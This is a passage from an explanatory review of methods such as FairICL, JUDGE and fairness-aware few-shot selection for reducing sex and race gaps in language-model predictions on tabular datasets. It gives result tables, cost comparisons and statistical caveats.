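| Model | Selection | Accuracy | Positive predictions | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Random | 69.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 7B | Balanced | 63.3% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
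| Llama-2 7B | FairICL | 68.5% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2 13B | Random | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 13B | Balanced | 74.6% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2 13B | FairICL | 75.7% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

FairICL lost little accuracy and reduced the gaps more than balancing did. The examples also helped the 13B model, though the researchers had chosen them using only the 7B model. The smallest gap, 0.01, is misleading. Its standard deviation over five runs is 0.04, which would be impossible if every gap were zero or positive. Some runs must have favored women and others men, so their gaps partly cancelled in the average. With that much variation, the typical gap would be about 0.03 in either direction.

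A further experiment shows why step 2 matters. When Bhaila and colleagues chose every attribute independently, they broke the link between sex and income, but also the useful links between other attributes and income. The 7B model's gap in positive predictions fell to 0.01, but its accuracy fell to 58.6%.

#### JUDGE

Halim and colleagues' method, JUDGE, builds one fixed prompt by trial and error. They first set aside a "jury" of labeled cases with equal numbers for every combination of group and label. They also reduce the pool of possible demonstrations, repeatedly adding the record least similar to those they already have. The search then tries each candidate as the first demonstration, keeps the one with the highest score on the jury, tries every remaining candidate as the second, and so on. The score is

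ω × (−demographic parity difference) + (1 − ω) × accuracy

where ω sets the importance of fairness. With ω = 0.5, a set with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.20 scores 0.30. A set with 76% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.33 and wins.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never changes an earlier choice, so it can miss the best combination. But it needs far fewer predictions than trying every combination. With 100 candidates and a jury of 40, choosing five demonstrations takes about 20,000 predictions, whereas trying every combination would mean testing about 75 million sets of five.

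Halim and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Averaging their results on Adult with five demonstrations gives:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.5% | 0.249 | 0.218 |
| Balanced | 67.7% | 0.293 | 0.227 |
| Written instruction to be fair | 73.9% | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| FairICL | 75.5% | 0.208 | 0.199 |
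| FCG | 76.6% | 0.143 | 0.135 |
| JUDGE | 77.6% | 0.113 | 0.059 |

For all four models, JUDGE had the smallest gaps on both measures, and balancing had a larger demographic parity difference than random selection. The comparison is a little unfair to balancing, because five examples can't be split equally among four combinations of sex and income. Halim and colleagues also tried ten examples, which can't be split equally either.

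The accuracies are also less impressive than they look. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes. If the test set had the same mix, a program that always answered "low" would have been about 76% accurate, with no gap on either measure. JUDGE's gaps aren't zero, so the models sometimes answered "high", but doing so less often could account for part of the improvement. The published measures don't show how many high earners the models correctly identified.

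When Llama-3 8B predicted reoffending, JUDGE cut the demographic parity difference from 0.209 with random examples to 0.105 and raised accuracy from 61.7% to 65.6%. Mistral 7B was only 54% accurate even with JUDGE, so its small difference of 0.055 is little evidence of fairness.

### Instructions and deliberately uneven examples

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, compared four other approaches on income, credit and health insurance data, with sex as the protected attribute:

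- For prompt optimization, a language model writes an instruction such as "Assign positive label to females and males equally often", sees the resulting rates for each group, and tries again, for 100 rounds.
- Soft prompt tuning trains 50 vectors in front of the input, with a penalty for unequal rates. It needs access to the model's internals.
- For few-shot selection, the researchers pick people who resemble the test person and are of the same sex, and vary the share of positive labels separately for men and women.
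- For self-refinement, the model predicts 40 cases at once, compares the rates for men and women, and changes some answers if they differ by more than 15 percentage points.

They measured fairness with ratios, so 1 is ideal. The table averages their results over four datasets and either two or three models. Each cell gives the figure before and after.

| Approach | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
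|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | 68.0% → 69.6% | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.82 |
| Few-shot selection | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.72 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.80 |
| Soft prompt tuning | 69.3% → 67.3% | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.68 → 0.86 |
| Self-refinement | 69.5% → 67.0% | 0.76 → 0.88 | 0.74 → 0.77 |

The parity figures for the first three approaches are optimistic because Cherepanova and colleagues calculated parity on the test set itself and mostly reported versions that reached at least 0.9 there. Among 100 instructions or 36 combinations of label shares, some will do well on a particular test set by chance. Calculating parity requires no true labels, so a developer could legitimately tune it on the people being judged, but shouldn't expect the same ratio for the next group of applicants.

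The few-shot results are the most relevant to the mix of examples, because they show that deliberately skewing the examples can work when balancing them fails. On Adult, as the share of positive examples shown for women increased, Llama-3 8B predicted high incomes for a steadily larger share of women, until that share exceeded the share for men. This trend did not appear when the people in the prompt were chosen at random, so the examples apparently have to resemble the person the model is judging. The labels in these examples were the model's own zero-shot predictions, so the method needs true labels only for 50 cases used to check accuracy.

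Demographic parity can improve while error rates become more unequal. For Mistral 7B on a newer income dataset, few-shot selection raised the demographic parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 but lowered the equalized odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. The method also gives men and women different prompts, which raises the same legal question as using separate thresholds for them.

Self-refinement has a different problem, which is that the gap it corrects may be due to chance. In a batch of 20 men and 20 women who each have a 30% chance of a positive prediction, the two groups' rates will still differ by more than 15 points nearly a quarter of the time. The model would then change some people's answers because of who else happened to be in the batch.

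### Cost and reliability compared with plain balancing

Plain balancing remains the cheapest option, since it requires only counting labels and groups. The alternatives need more data or access:

| Approach | Group labels | Labeled data beyond the prompt | Access to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain balancing | For the examples | A pool to choose from | Text answers | Almost none |
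| Calibration | No | Usually none | Label probabilities | Up to about 100 generated texts |
| FCG | For pool and validation set | Both sets | Text answers | Repeated validation runs |
| FairICL | For all training records | 30,000 records | Internals of a small model | Training the vectors |
| JUDGE | For pool and jury | Both sets | Text answers | Thousands of predictions |
| Uneven similar examples | For everyone, including test cases | About 50 cases | Text answers | A test run for each combination |
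| Optimized instruction | For the cases used to measure parity | About 50 cases | Text answers | About 100 test runs |

The extra effort seems worthwhile on the datasets tested, where JUDGE, FCG and FairICL all had smaller average gaps than balancing. JUDGE and FCG also address the problem that made balancing unreliable, since they measure how a set of examples affects the model's decisions instead of only counting what is in the set.

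Methods that select in-context examples by measuring the gap between groups on a validation set depend heavily on the cases in that set. With 40 people, 20 per group, a single changed answer moves the gap by 5 percentage points, so a search over hundreds of example sets can easily pick one that scored well by chance. *SMITE* (2025) also questions the common practice of using the same validation set for every test case. A validation set without any older women, for instance, can't be used to measure how a prompt affects them.

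A search that needs less compute might make larger juries practical. *Easier to Judge than to Find* draws sets of examples at random and uses small helper models to predict whether the large model will succeed with them, stopping at the first promising set. The helpers predict only whether answers will be correct, so a developer would first have to train them to predict gaps between groups as well.

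A set of examples that works well for one model may also not suit another. With the same random selection on Adult, the demographic parity difference was 0.394 for Gemma-2 9B and 0.185 for Llama-3 8B. Because JUDGE tailors its prompt to one model's answers, a developer who switches models would need to run the search again, or at least test the old prompt on each group.
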